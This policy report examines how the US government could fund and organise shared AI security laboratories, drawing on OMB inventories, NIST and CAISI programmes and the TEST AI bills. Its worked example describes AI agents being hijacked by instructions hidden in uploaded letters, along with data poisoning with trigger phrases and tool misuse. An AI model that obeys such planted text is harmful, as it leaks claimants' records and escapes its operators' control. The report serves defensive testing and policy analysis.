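# Shared AI security laboratories for government: central testing, funding and hand-over to agencies

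## What an AI security laboratory does and who could pay for it

An AI security laboratory attacks AI systems as an adversary would, so that the people who run a system learn how it can fail before someone hostile does. This practice, usually called red-teaming, grew out of ordinary computer security, and some practitioners think it should remain part of it. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, written in November 2024 for CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, argues that AI testing is a branch of software testing, since ordinary programs also endanger people, break on unfamiliar input and fail on some runs but not others. It accepts that the tools and techniques differ. By then, CISA had begun to receive requests to test language models.

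A shared laboratory tests AI systems for more than one agency, using its own staff, computing and test methods. The alternative is agency-level capability, where an agency has its own staff, tools and budget for testing the AI systems it uses. The choice has become pressing in the US federal government because agencies are adopting AI much faster than they are hiring people who can test it.

### How much there is to test, and who could test it

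The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, completed its latest inventory of federal AI in April 2026. The inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is the main basis for a consequential decision. About half of the total, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

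Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth in federal AI use cases at 69 percent, while news coverage put it at 105 percent. The 69 percent figure is better because it starts from the 2,133 use cases in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) as of January 2025, while the 105 percent figure starts from an early count for 2024 of 1,757.

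None of these totals measures a testing workload well. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not require agencies to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately, and Brookings found offices that had entered the same tool several times. The trend is clearer for generative AI, which attackers can often steer with plain text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies it reviewed.

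AI uses are also concentrated in large agencies. Brookings calculates an average of 211 per large agency, 48 per midsize agency and five per small agency. The simplest argument for sharing a team of security specialists is that an agency with five AI uses cannot keep one busy.

An agency would also struggle to hire the team. Brookings found that about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mention AI. It found only 160 full-time listings since the start of 2025 that require AI expertise. Listings are a rough proxy because they leave out contractors and staff who learned on the job, and most AI jobs are not security jobs. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, for which the Institute for Law & AI interviewed practitioners, offers more direct evidence. It describes the government's AI security teams as "typically small, overextended", with most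 of the expertise in companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the fast hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take more than a year. The institute was studying crises, but routine testing draws on the same people. It sorts them into eight types, from model evaluators to hardware engineers and data forensics experts, so an agency that hired two of these specialists would still have large gaps.

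According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact AI uses lacked some of the information on risk measures that OMB requires. Some agencies may have tested their systems without recording it.

### One test, from threat model to retest

Suppose a benefits agency wants to deploy an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can act as well as write. The agent would open a claimant's file, read the forms and medical letters, summarise them for a caseworker and email the claimant about anything missing. The example is invented but plausible, since Brookings counted 17 AI uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing.

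The testers begin with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what they want and what they can reach. Claimants supply much of the file, so anyone who can apply for benefits can put text in front of the agent. A dishonest claimant may want a flattering summary, while a thief wants other people's records. A caseworker with a grudge is also a possible attacker, and already has a login. The agency and the testers also agree on which outcomes count as failures. They might count a single leaked record, for example, but not a clumsy summary.

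Next, testers need access to the system. With only an account, they can do no more than an outsider could. To do more, they need the agent's instructions, its logs, a copy of the system filled with fictitious claimants, and sometimes the developer's help, such as a version of the model with its safeguards off. A contract can block all of this. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose draft licence for an AI product forbade any "test or review" until last-minute negotiations removed the clause.

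Federal agencies have more protection, because OMB's 2025 procurement rules direct them to sign contracts that let them test. The rules also forbid terms that stop an agency from "internally disclosing" a vendor's test results. It is unclear whether a laboratory in another department counts as internal. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that outside evaluators working for the agency count as internal, and a shared laboratory would depend on OMB's answer.

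Testers then attack the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a claimant might upload a doctor's letter with a line in white type that tells the agent to email the last ten files it opened to an outside address. The weakness is structural because the model receives the agency's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. If the agent carries out the attacker's task, testers call the result agent hijacking.

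Data poisoning happens earlier. The America First Policy Institute describes model poisoning as an attack that sabotages or compromises a model during training. If the benefits agency tuned its agent on old case decisions, someone who had added falsified cases to the archive could train it to favour any claim containing a certain phrase. Testers who see only the finished agent may never try that phrase, so they ask for the training data too. Data extraction means getting the agent to reveal information it should withhold, such as another claimant's diagnosis or passages that the model memorised in training. Misuse of tools means using the agent's legitimate powers for the attacker's ends, such as emailing records out or using the search function to open files that have nothing to do with the claim. In practice attackers combine these methods, often using injection to gain control of the agent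 and then its tools to do the damage.

The Commerce centre, the US government's civilian AI testing body, has published a worked example. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, uses AgentDojo, an open test kit from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank). In each trial, the agent receives a legitimate job, encounters data with an attack planted in it, and either completes the attacker's task or does not. The centre's staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding harsher attacks, including one that sends all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, which is close to what the benefits agency has to fear.

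The share of attacks that succeed can be a misleading score. Across five attacker tasks the average was 57 percent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than the average and would matter far more. The score also depends on the number of attempts, and the average rose to 80 percent when the staff tried each attack 25 times.

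If each attempt works with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even an attack that works only once in 200 tries has an above 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once if it is sent in 1,000 uploaded letters.

A good score also has to cover usefulness, since an agent that refuses to open any file is perfectly secure but useless. AgentDojo measures both security and usefulness, according to the UK AI Security Institute's guide, *AgentDojo*. Testers do better to check what happened in the system, such as whether an email was sent, than to rely on the agent's own account.

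The laboratory reports each successful attack to the agency, with the steps to reproduce it, the likely damage and a suggested fix. Others do most of the repairs. The developer can train the model to resist a particular attack. The agency or its contractor can limit the agent to one file at a time, cut off email to unknown addresses, or make a caseworker approve each message. A blunter fix is to give the agent a smaller job. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but warns that this still adds risks.

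When the developer releases a new version of the model, part of the test result no longer applies. The model in the CAISI experiment was an upgrade, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and it resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest of them worked 11 percent of the time. American and British red-teamers then developed attacks for the new model on one set of tasks and measured them on another that they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time, but a laboratory that only reran its old test would have reported that the model had become more secure.

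That model is long out of date, but newer models have the same problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from March 2026, draws on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each.

### Testing the model and testing the system

Model testing examines an AI model by itself, regardless of which agency will use it. System testing examines the model as deployed, with an agency's data, tools, permissions and users. The AgentDojo experiments are close to model testing because they used a simulated bank and workspace, not those of a real organisation.

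In the 2026 contest, the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which helps any agency choosing between them. CAISI reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on weaker ones, though not the other way round. One team's collection of attacks can therefore serve every agency that buys any of these models, so there is little sense in twenty agencies each building their own.

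But the benefits agency cannot determine its own risk from a model test alone. Suppose the model follows an attacker's planted instructions in 2 percent of trials. If the agent can only read the open file and write a summary, the attacker can only skew the summary, but if it can search the whole claims database and send email, the attacker may get the database. The risk differs at the same 2 percent rate because of the agent's permissions, which the agency sets and may change without telling any laboratory.

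System testing also covers the people who use the system. In a randomised trial in Colorado, an AI tool helped staff with fact-finding in benefits cases. Ho and colleagues report that reviewers rated the tool well, but that the trial did not find the time savings its designers had expected. The trial measured usefulness, not security. A security trial would have to measure whether a busy caseworker notices when a summary is wrong, which is just as hard to determine from outside.

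OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use. In the terms used here, this is system testing. The agency is responsible for the testing even if someone else carries it out. Ho and colleagues stress that the requirement rests on executive guidance rather than statute. A later administration can therefore withdraw it.

### What a laboratory needs, and what each test adds

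A laboratory needs specialists, computing, secure rooms for sensitive data, and agreements that give it access to developers' models. Each involves some costs that the laboratory must pay before its first test and others that grow with the amount of work.

| Need | Fixed cost | Cost that rises with each test |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Core salaries, recruitment, clearances, upkeep of the attack collection | Days spent learning one system, attacking it and writing the report |
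| Computing | Own machines or reserved cloud capacity | Model usage fees and long automated attack runs |
| Secure rooms | Construction, approval, guards, isolated networks | Little, until the rooms are full |
| Access agreements | Negotiating standing terms with each developer | Extra terms for one agency's data and contractors |

Model testing has mostly fixed costs, while system testing has mostly variable costs, chiefly labour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department body that houses the Commerce centre, ran a pilot that combined model testing, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. Ho and colleagues report that assessing seven applications took 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and more than 1,500 expert annotations, and these were only stand-ins, such as a meal planner, with no confidential files to protect.

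The price of a test depends on who pays the laboratory's fixed costs. Under full-cost pricing, users pay the extra cost of each test plus a share of the fixed costs. Under direct-cost pricing, they pay only the extra cost, and a central funder covers the rest. Suppose fixed costs are $10 million a year and each test adds $100,000. The full-cost price is then $600,000 per test at 20 tests a year and $200,000 at 100, while the direct-cost price is $100,000 at either volume. A laboratory that charges full cost is therefore most expensive when it is new and has few customers, which may keep customers away.

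### Three ways to arrange it

A permanent central laboratory tests for agencies indefinitely. Government pays the fixed costs once and the specialists stay busy, but they must learn every agency's systems from outside, and the benefits agency may wait in a queue behind larger departments. A laboratory intended to be permanent can also still close. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the government, had an evaluation office that completed more than 120 studies across agencies from 2015 onward, but Ho and colleagues note that the office no longer exists.

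A transitional laboratory starts out the same way but plans a hand-over, in which the agency takes on the testing work and its cost. The benefits agency's staff might first sit in on tests, then run them under supervision, then run and pay for them alone. This depends on the agency having staff and money on the agreed date. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, as Brookings points out, so an agency taking over in October 2028 has to start budgeting for the work in spring 2027.

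If each agency runs its own laboratory, no hand-over is needed, and each pays its own fixed costs. That could suit the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported 367 AI uses, 215 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive, but it makes little sense for an agency with five uses. A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which a central laboratory tests models and the larger agencies test systems.

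### Where the money could come from

The simplest way to fund the laboratory is a direct appropriation, in which Congress gives it money and agencies need not pay per test. This covers fixed costs well but makes the laboratory depend on the yearly budget. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) describes the stopgap law of September 2026, which holds most programmes at the previous year's funding level and bars agencies from starting projects that had no money that year. Under that law, a new laboratory that needed its own appropriation would have to wait for a full-year budget or a special exception.

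Agencies can also pay for what they use. When one government body does work for another and charges for it, this is called reimbursable work, and its general legal basis is the Economy Act of 1932. An agency may place an order with another if it has the money, the order is in the government's interest, the other body can do the work or obtain it by contract, and a private firm could not supply it as conveniently or cheaply. The price must reflect actual cost, which can include a share of overheads. The customer's money keeps its original expiry date. If the benefits agency orders a test with one-year funds and the laboratory has not committed them to the job by the end of the year, the agency must release what is left. A retest after next spring's model update may therefore need a new order paid from a new budget.

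A working capital fund makes it routine to charge customers for services. Congress authorises the fund with some starting money, customers pay into it, and the receipts pay for the next round of work, usually without a new appropriation each year. The fund can spread costs across busy and slack periods and save for equipment, but it still needs enough customers to recover its costs over time.

The Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017, works more like a lender. GSA administers it, and a board headed by the federal chief information officer approves projects. By June 2025 it had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Brookings reports that the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce centre was then called, received $10 million from the fund, which sets a precedent for using it to support AI testing.

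Under the fund's guidelines, agencies start repaying within a year of the first transfer and finish within five years, unless OMB agrees otherwise. GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 percent for new projects in February 2024 and since May 2025 has given priority to full repayment, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work. The losses a testing laboratory prevents don't appear as savings in anyone's budget, so it would have to repay from fees or appropriations. The fund's future is also uncertain. Its authority to make new investments lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September*. The stopgap law extends that authority only to 11 December 2026. The fund could help buy a laboratory's first machines, but it is poorly suited to paying salaries over the long term.

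Government can also contract the work to a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a contractor runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. MITRE and RAND both run FFRDCs, and the Institute for Law & AI lists them among the organizations that already have AI security expertise. A contractor can also hire outside the civil service's pay limits. Other agencies can usually buy an FFRDC's time through its sponsor. The contractor employs the testers, but the money still has to come from the sponsor's appropriation or from the agencies that order the tests.

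## The 2022 proposal for one federal testbed

Tina Huang's *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (2022) made an early case for a shared laboratory in the US government. Huang, who managed policy programmes at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published the proposal in January of that year, ten months before ChatGPT came out. She wanted one facility at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test the AI that agencies buy and use to serve the public. Her examples included a student-loan chatbot at the Department of Education and tools the Social Security Administration used to find people likely to qualify for benefits.

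The testbed would have covered security, including data poisoning and data extraction, as well as fairness and robustness (whether a system keeps working as intended in new conditions). It would not have covered AI that an agency built for itself or used only for internal work.

### From information packet to report card

Huang chose NIST because its mission is measurement and it already ran testbeds for other technologies. GSA could lend subject experts from its AI Center of Excellence, a team that helped agencies adopt AI. They would know how agencies work, which NIST's researchers might not. They would also have a conflict of interest that Huang does not discuss, because their team existed to speed up adoption, which a bad test result would slow down. Huang wanted the staff to include ethicists, economists, lawyers and anthropologists as well as engineers and data scientists.

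An agency would first send NIST an information packet for each model. The packet would cover the model's purpose and designer, its data and their sources, the people it affects, and any proxy it uses for success. For example, a hiring model might use resemblance to past hires as a proxy for merit.

The invented benefits agency could provide some of this information about its AI agent. It could explain what the agent is for and hand over the old case decisions it had used for tuning, but it probably could not describe the data the developer used to train the underlying model. Huang's list has no entry for the tools an agent can use, the files it can open or the outsiders who can supply text it reads. Those details largely determine how much damage a prompt injection can do. She left the list open-ended, so NIST could add them.

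Researchers would then decide how to test that model. Huang rejected a uniform set of tests because models differ so much in their uses and in the harm they can cause. Her best evidence is that AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration for detecting a collapsed lung were highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at a second, where the patients were different. This is a good argument for system testing, since a result from one agency may not hold at the next. It also weakens the financial case for a single testbed, because staff who start afresh with each system can reuse less of their work.

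After testing, the agency would get a report card with no pass mark. It would cover the test methods and the reasons for choosing them, the results, the implications for the people affected, the ways the model could malfunction and advice on monitoring it after deployment. Huang wants NIST to require a packet for each model an agency submits, but she does not say whether agencies must submit models or whether they could go ahead with a system after a bad report.

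### Money, capacity and hand-over

The proposal has no budget and does not say whether agencies would pay fees. It also does not estimate how many systems the testbed could handle, which matters because custom testing takes so much labour. Agencies now report about 64 high-impact AI uses for every application in NIST's later pilot, and the results of a single round of testing would soon be out of date. A free testbed would need a rule for deciding who goes first.

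Huang's proposal has no plan for a hand-over either. Agencies would keep returning to NIST, but the advice on monitoring assumes that each agency has someone who can follow it. An agency with no testers could receive an excellent report card for a system and have nobody to notice if the system behaved differently six months later.

### The TEST AI Act

Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill with a similar aim in October 2023. It paired NIST with the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. The Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* (2023), a one-page summary, describes Energy as the only agency with the computing and data needed to build and test advanced AI. This is a better reason to build models at Energy than to test them there, because the benefits agency's agent would probably run on a commercial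 provider's computers, and testers could attack it over an ordinary connection. A stronger reason to involve Energy is that it can host classified tests, which the bill also provided for.

The Senate Commerce Committee then replaced the whole text. The version it reported in December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), is closer to Huang's plan than the later bills are. NIST and the Department of Energy would have run a joint pilot with one or more testbeds and a "primary focus" on AI that agencies use or are considering. The pilot would have included red-teaming and blue-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses in a working system and suggest fixes to an owner who needs an independent review.

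The pilot would have had to start within a year of enactment and end six years after that deadline. NIST and Energy would have had to evaluate it within three years of the start and every year after that, which would have given Congress time to renew it. But the bill did not assign the testing to anyone after the pilot ended, and it did not require agencies to build up their own staff. It authorised no money. It would also have repealed the standing testbed provision in NIST's statute, so once the pilot ended, NIST would have had less explicit authority to run testbeds than before.

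That bill died when the Congress ended in January 2025. Luján tried again in May with the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), which is further from Huang's proposal. It would use testbeds to develop measurement standards for evaluating the AI that agencies use. An agency might get better standards from this, but it could not count on a test of its own system. A working group of at most ten people would write the strategy. The group would include members from Commerce, Energy, NIST, companies and universities, but the bill reserves no seats for the other agencies whose AI the standards would cover.

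The two departments would have 180 days to sign an agreement, Commerce would have another 90 to set up the working group, and the group would have a year to write its strategy. If every step took the full time allowed, NIST would have 95 days left to develop the testbeds before the bill's two-year deadline. This version has no end date and again authorises no money. NIST would not report to Congress on the funding and staff it needed until after the first demonstration.

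In July 2026, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), still listed the bill only as introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a broader bill from February 2026, keeps part of the idea. It would create a NIST and Energy testbed programme, also with a seven-year limit. Its priorities include AI that can carry out cyberattacks or contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It would also offer voluntary tests to companies that sell foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run. Most of this is model testing, but the bill would also have the Commerce centre produce resources that help agencies run their own evaluations. That provision is the closest any of these bills comes to a hand-over, though an agency would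 still have to find the people to use the resources.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has started a testbed without waiting for these bills. NIST (2026) set out the AI Technology Evaluation programme, or AITE, in a road map dated 24 July 2026, with evaluations due to begin in August. An organisation gives NIST a dataset that outsiders cannot access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes their scores on a leaderboard. Because developers never see the data, they cannot train their models on the answers, a practice that often makes benchmark scores misleadingly high.

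The first three tasks all involve images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on human genome variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. All three tasks measure the errors a model makes in normal use, and none measures what happens when somebody attacks it.

AITE is housed where Huang wanted, and like her proposal, it matches each test to the intended use. An agency could take part by supplying data. For example, a benefits agency might submit old claim forms, with the names removed, and ask which models are best at spotting a missing document. It would get an answer without running the evaluation itself.

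But the agency would learn little from the programme about its own deployed system. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules, and the main output is a public score without advice on monitoring. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data. Publishing everything would also be a poor policy for security tests, because a detailed account of a successful attack on a live government system would help later attackers.

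NIST addresses capacity, which Huang did not. In the first phase it will accept only a "very limited number" of additional tests and models, and test models in the order they arrive. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. In the early phases it will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests, so an agency whose data is sensitive or hard to add may wait longest. NIST lists adequate security for sensitive operational data among its goals for the finished programme. The road map mentions no fee, budget or hand-over.

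### When one laboratory is cheaper than ten

Huang makes no financial argument, but any plan for a single testbed assumes that sharing fixed costs saves money. An example with invented costs can show when it does.

Suppose an agency's own laboratory costs $6 million a year to keep open, plus $50,000 per test, and a central laboratory costs $15 million a year, plus $75,000 per test. The extra $25,000 per test is the context cost, which covers the time central staff spend learning an agency's data, software and rules. The agency's own staff already know these. For scale, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from April 2026, would authorise $10 million for the Commerce centre in fiscal 2027.

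Ten agencies each need 20 tests a year:

- Separate laboratories: 10 × ($6 million + 20 × $50,000) = $70 million
- One central laboratory: $15 million + 200 × $75,000 = $30 million

With ten agencies, the centre spends $5 million more on tests than separate laboratories would, but saves $45 million in fixed costs. It also costs less with three agencies ($19.5 million, against $21 million for separate laboratories), but more with two ($18 million against $14 million).

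The sums change once the centre exists and government is paying its fixed costs anyway. If one agency then leaves, government saves only what the centre would have spent on that agency's tests. Let n be the number of tests the agency needs each year and k the context cost per test in dollars. Its own laboratory is cheaper for government when

6,000,000 + 50,000n < (50,000 + k)n

The 50,000n terms cancel, leaving n > 6,000,000 / k. If the context cost k is $25,000, the agency needs more than 240 tests a year.

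If all ten agencies left together and government closed the centre, it would also save the centre's $15 million. That saving is $1.5 million per agency, which would offset part of the $6 million cost of each new laboratory and lower the threshold to 180 tests each. The threshold is higher for an agency leaving alone because government would still pay the centre's fixed costs.

The result moves a great deal with the context cost:

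| Context cost per test | Central cost per test | Yearly tests above which one agency's own laboratory is cheaper | Central total for ten agencies with 20 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $60,000 | 600 | $27 million |
| $25,000 | $75,000 | 240 | $30 million |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | 120 | $35 million |
| $100,000 | $150,000 | 60 | $45 million |
| $300,000 | $350,000 | 20 | $85 million |

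Separate laboratories cost $70 million in every row of the table, so the centre loses its cost advantage when the context cost reaches $225,000. For pure model testing, the context cost is close to zero, so no volume of tests would justify a second laboratory on cost alone. System testing has a higher context cost, but neither Huang nor the TEST AI bills give a figure for it.

The formula assumes that central staff must learn about the agency from scratch for every test. If the same testers keep returning, later tests should cost less and the threshold should rise. The formula also assumes that the centre can take on any amount of work without growing, which favours the centre too much. If serving one busy agency required another $3 million a year in staff and machines, government would also save that money when the agency left, and the threshold would halve to 120.

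The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact AI uses. Testing each one once a year would require 215 tests, close to but below the threshold of 240. Testing each one twice, perhaps because the developer had updated the model, would require 430.

An agency, however, considers the price it pays, not the total cost to government. Suppose one of the ten agencies needs 100 tests a year and the other nine need 20 each. Under full-cost pricing, the centre spreads its $15 million over 280 tests and charges about $129,000 for each. The busy agency would pay $12.9 million a year, but its own laboratory would cost only $11 million, so it has a reason to leave. If it left, the centre would save only $7.5 million a year, leaving government $3.5 million a year worse off. The price for the other nine would rise to about $158,000 per test. Under direct-cost pricing, the busy agency would pay $7.5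 million and stay.

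## The Commerce Department's AI testing centre

The Commerce centre, which is part of NIST, is the closest thing the US government has to the central laboratory in that example. It tests leading AI models, mainly for national security risks, and has no power to require testing. Its budget of about $10 million a year would not cover the $15 million in fixed costs that the example assumed.

### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

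The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute, which was at first supposed to do a great deal for agencies. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) described it as a "centralized resource for AI testing and evaluation", needed because agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI before deploying it. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) made the usual argument for sharing, that agencies would not each have to solve the same AI security problems. Agencies seemed to want the help, since the fund's call for AI proposals had drawn 40 inquiries from them.

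Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its name. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. After the order, CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

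The centre has stayed at NIST and still depends on developers' cooperation, but its stated priorities have moved away from agencies. NIST (2026) listed five priorities in March 2026: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include testing for agencies, though the work on secure deployment could help them.

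### What the centre tests

Developers give the centre access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. These help because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses a request, and an attacker may later find a way around the refusal. The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, though the National Security Agency leads classified model testing under Executive Order 14409.

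By the time the three newer signatories joined, the centre had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one model test can serve many agencies.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to sign, or sign and later withdraw. The centre can test a model with downloadable weights without anyone's permission, but for closed models it needs the developer's help to do more than an ordinary customer could.

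For an agency that wants to deploy an agent, the centre's most useful published work is its two studies of agent hijacking, described earlier. More recently, the centre worked with Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, on DualChem, a benchmark for "dual-use" chemistry knowledge, which can serve both good and harmful ends. Scale AI released it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem asks realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful substance or a dangerous one.

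Experts curated 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis and the handling of chemical information, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private, as NIST does with its AITE data, and tested about 30 leading models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers expected models to refuse most often when risk was high and benefit low, but found no such pattern.

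The findings on refusals are more informative than the accuracy scores. Scale wants to know how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning how much it adds to what a novice could already do. A correct answer is only indirect evidence of uplift. A direct test would compare novices who use the model with novices who work without it.

The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale brought experience in building evaluations. They worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and equipment but not to pay its partner. This lets a small centre take part in work it could not afford alone, and gives the partner a commercial interest in follow-up work. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in other fields to give government "a true governmentwide testing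 capacity".

### TRAINS: agencies lend experts to the centre

In November 2024 the centre formed a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Besides the centre, its first members came from the departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (including CISA), and Health and Human Services (through the National Institutes of Health). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

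Members lend specialists, equipment and other resources. Together they develop test methods, assess national security risks and red-team advanced models in fields from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure. The centre needs someone who knows the subject to judge whether a model's advice on radiological material, for example, is dangerous or nonsense. Borrowing specialists is sensible because the centre could not employ one in every field on $10 million a year.

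The agencies mostly supply expertise to the centre. Staff who join a test may return with new skills, so TRAINS probably builds some capability in the agencies, but these agencies already have strong technical staff. The benefits agency has little expertise to offer the taskforce, and it worries mainly about hidden instructions in a doctor's letter, not about weapons.

The centre's capacity is also uncertain because members contribute specialists instead of money. No agency has to approve an invoice, but a member can recall its specialists when its own workload rises. The centre would then have to replace them from its own budget or drop the work.

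### USAi: the centre lends methods to agencies

The centre's partnership with GSA, announced in March 2026, is aimed more directly at civilian agencies. It supports USAi, GSA's secure cloud platform, where agencies can try AI tools for chat, writing code and summarising documents before adopting them. The centre supplies testing tools and advice on testing methods. The two bodies also plan to write evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

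Accounts differ on who does the testing. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the centre will select benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. GSA's announcement says the centre will help GSA do both. GSA's wording is more likely to be right, since GSA is a party to the agreement. If so, the partnership builds testing skill at GSA, itself a central provider. The announcement gives no budget, deadline or number of tests.

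Tests in real workflows are the closest the centre comes to system testing for civilian agencies. The benefits agency could use a trial on USAi to find out whether a model summarises medical letters well and how often it follows instructions hidden in them. The trial would not show what happens once the agency connects the model to its claims database and email, unless GSA's testers could reproduce those connections.

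The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was meant to enable agencies to evaluate AI themselves, and GSA presents the partnership as part of that plan. But the partnership offers tools without staff or a budget, and it includes no plan for a hand-over. The benefits agency may have a checklist that includes testing for prompt injection, but someone still has to write the malicious letters, run them hundreds of times and read the logs.

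The White House's view of NIST's role may also limit what agencies receive. Hansen reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wants NIST to focus on standards and a common evaluation framework, and to leave sector-specific measures to industry. In benefits processing, vendors might then devise the measures agencies use to judge the vendors' own products.

An agency is more likely to build its own capability if it gets its own money. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, won $28.4 million from the Technology Modernization Fund for a project that began in December 2025. The project includes infrastructure to build and test AI models for nuclear security, as well as wildfire tracking and a radiological assessment tool. The award is nearly three times the Commerce centre's, although it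 covers much more than AI testing. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Our investments* listed none of the money as transferred.

### The centre's money, year by year

Congress gave the AI Safety Institute its first $10 million for fiscal 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12 percent in the same budget round. Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte had asked for another $10 million for the institute but did not get it, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

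In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund added $10 million. Stevens welcomed what she called a one-time grant, but said the work needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". NIST has to repay at least some of the money, so the award was not strictly a grant. Five months earlier, GSA had introduced the 50 percent minimum repayment. GAO explains that only GSA and OMB together could approve an exception. Unless NIST obtained one, it owes between $5 million and $10 million.

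The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that NIST has received all the money and committed $6.2 million of it. It lists repayment as 20 percent complete, which would fit the first of five equal annual payments. Each payment would then be $1 million to $2 million. If NIST pays from the centre's own allocation, the payments will use 10 to 20 percent of a $10 million budget each year until about 2029. The centre has no fee income, so the award works largely as an advance on its future appropriations.

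GSA hoped that a central testing resource would save the government billions of dollars. GAO found that 11 projects had realised savings by June 2025. The centre was not one of them, but it had received its funding less than a year earlier.

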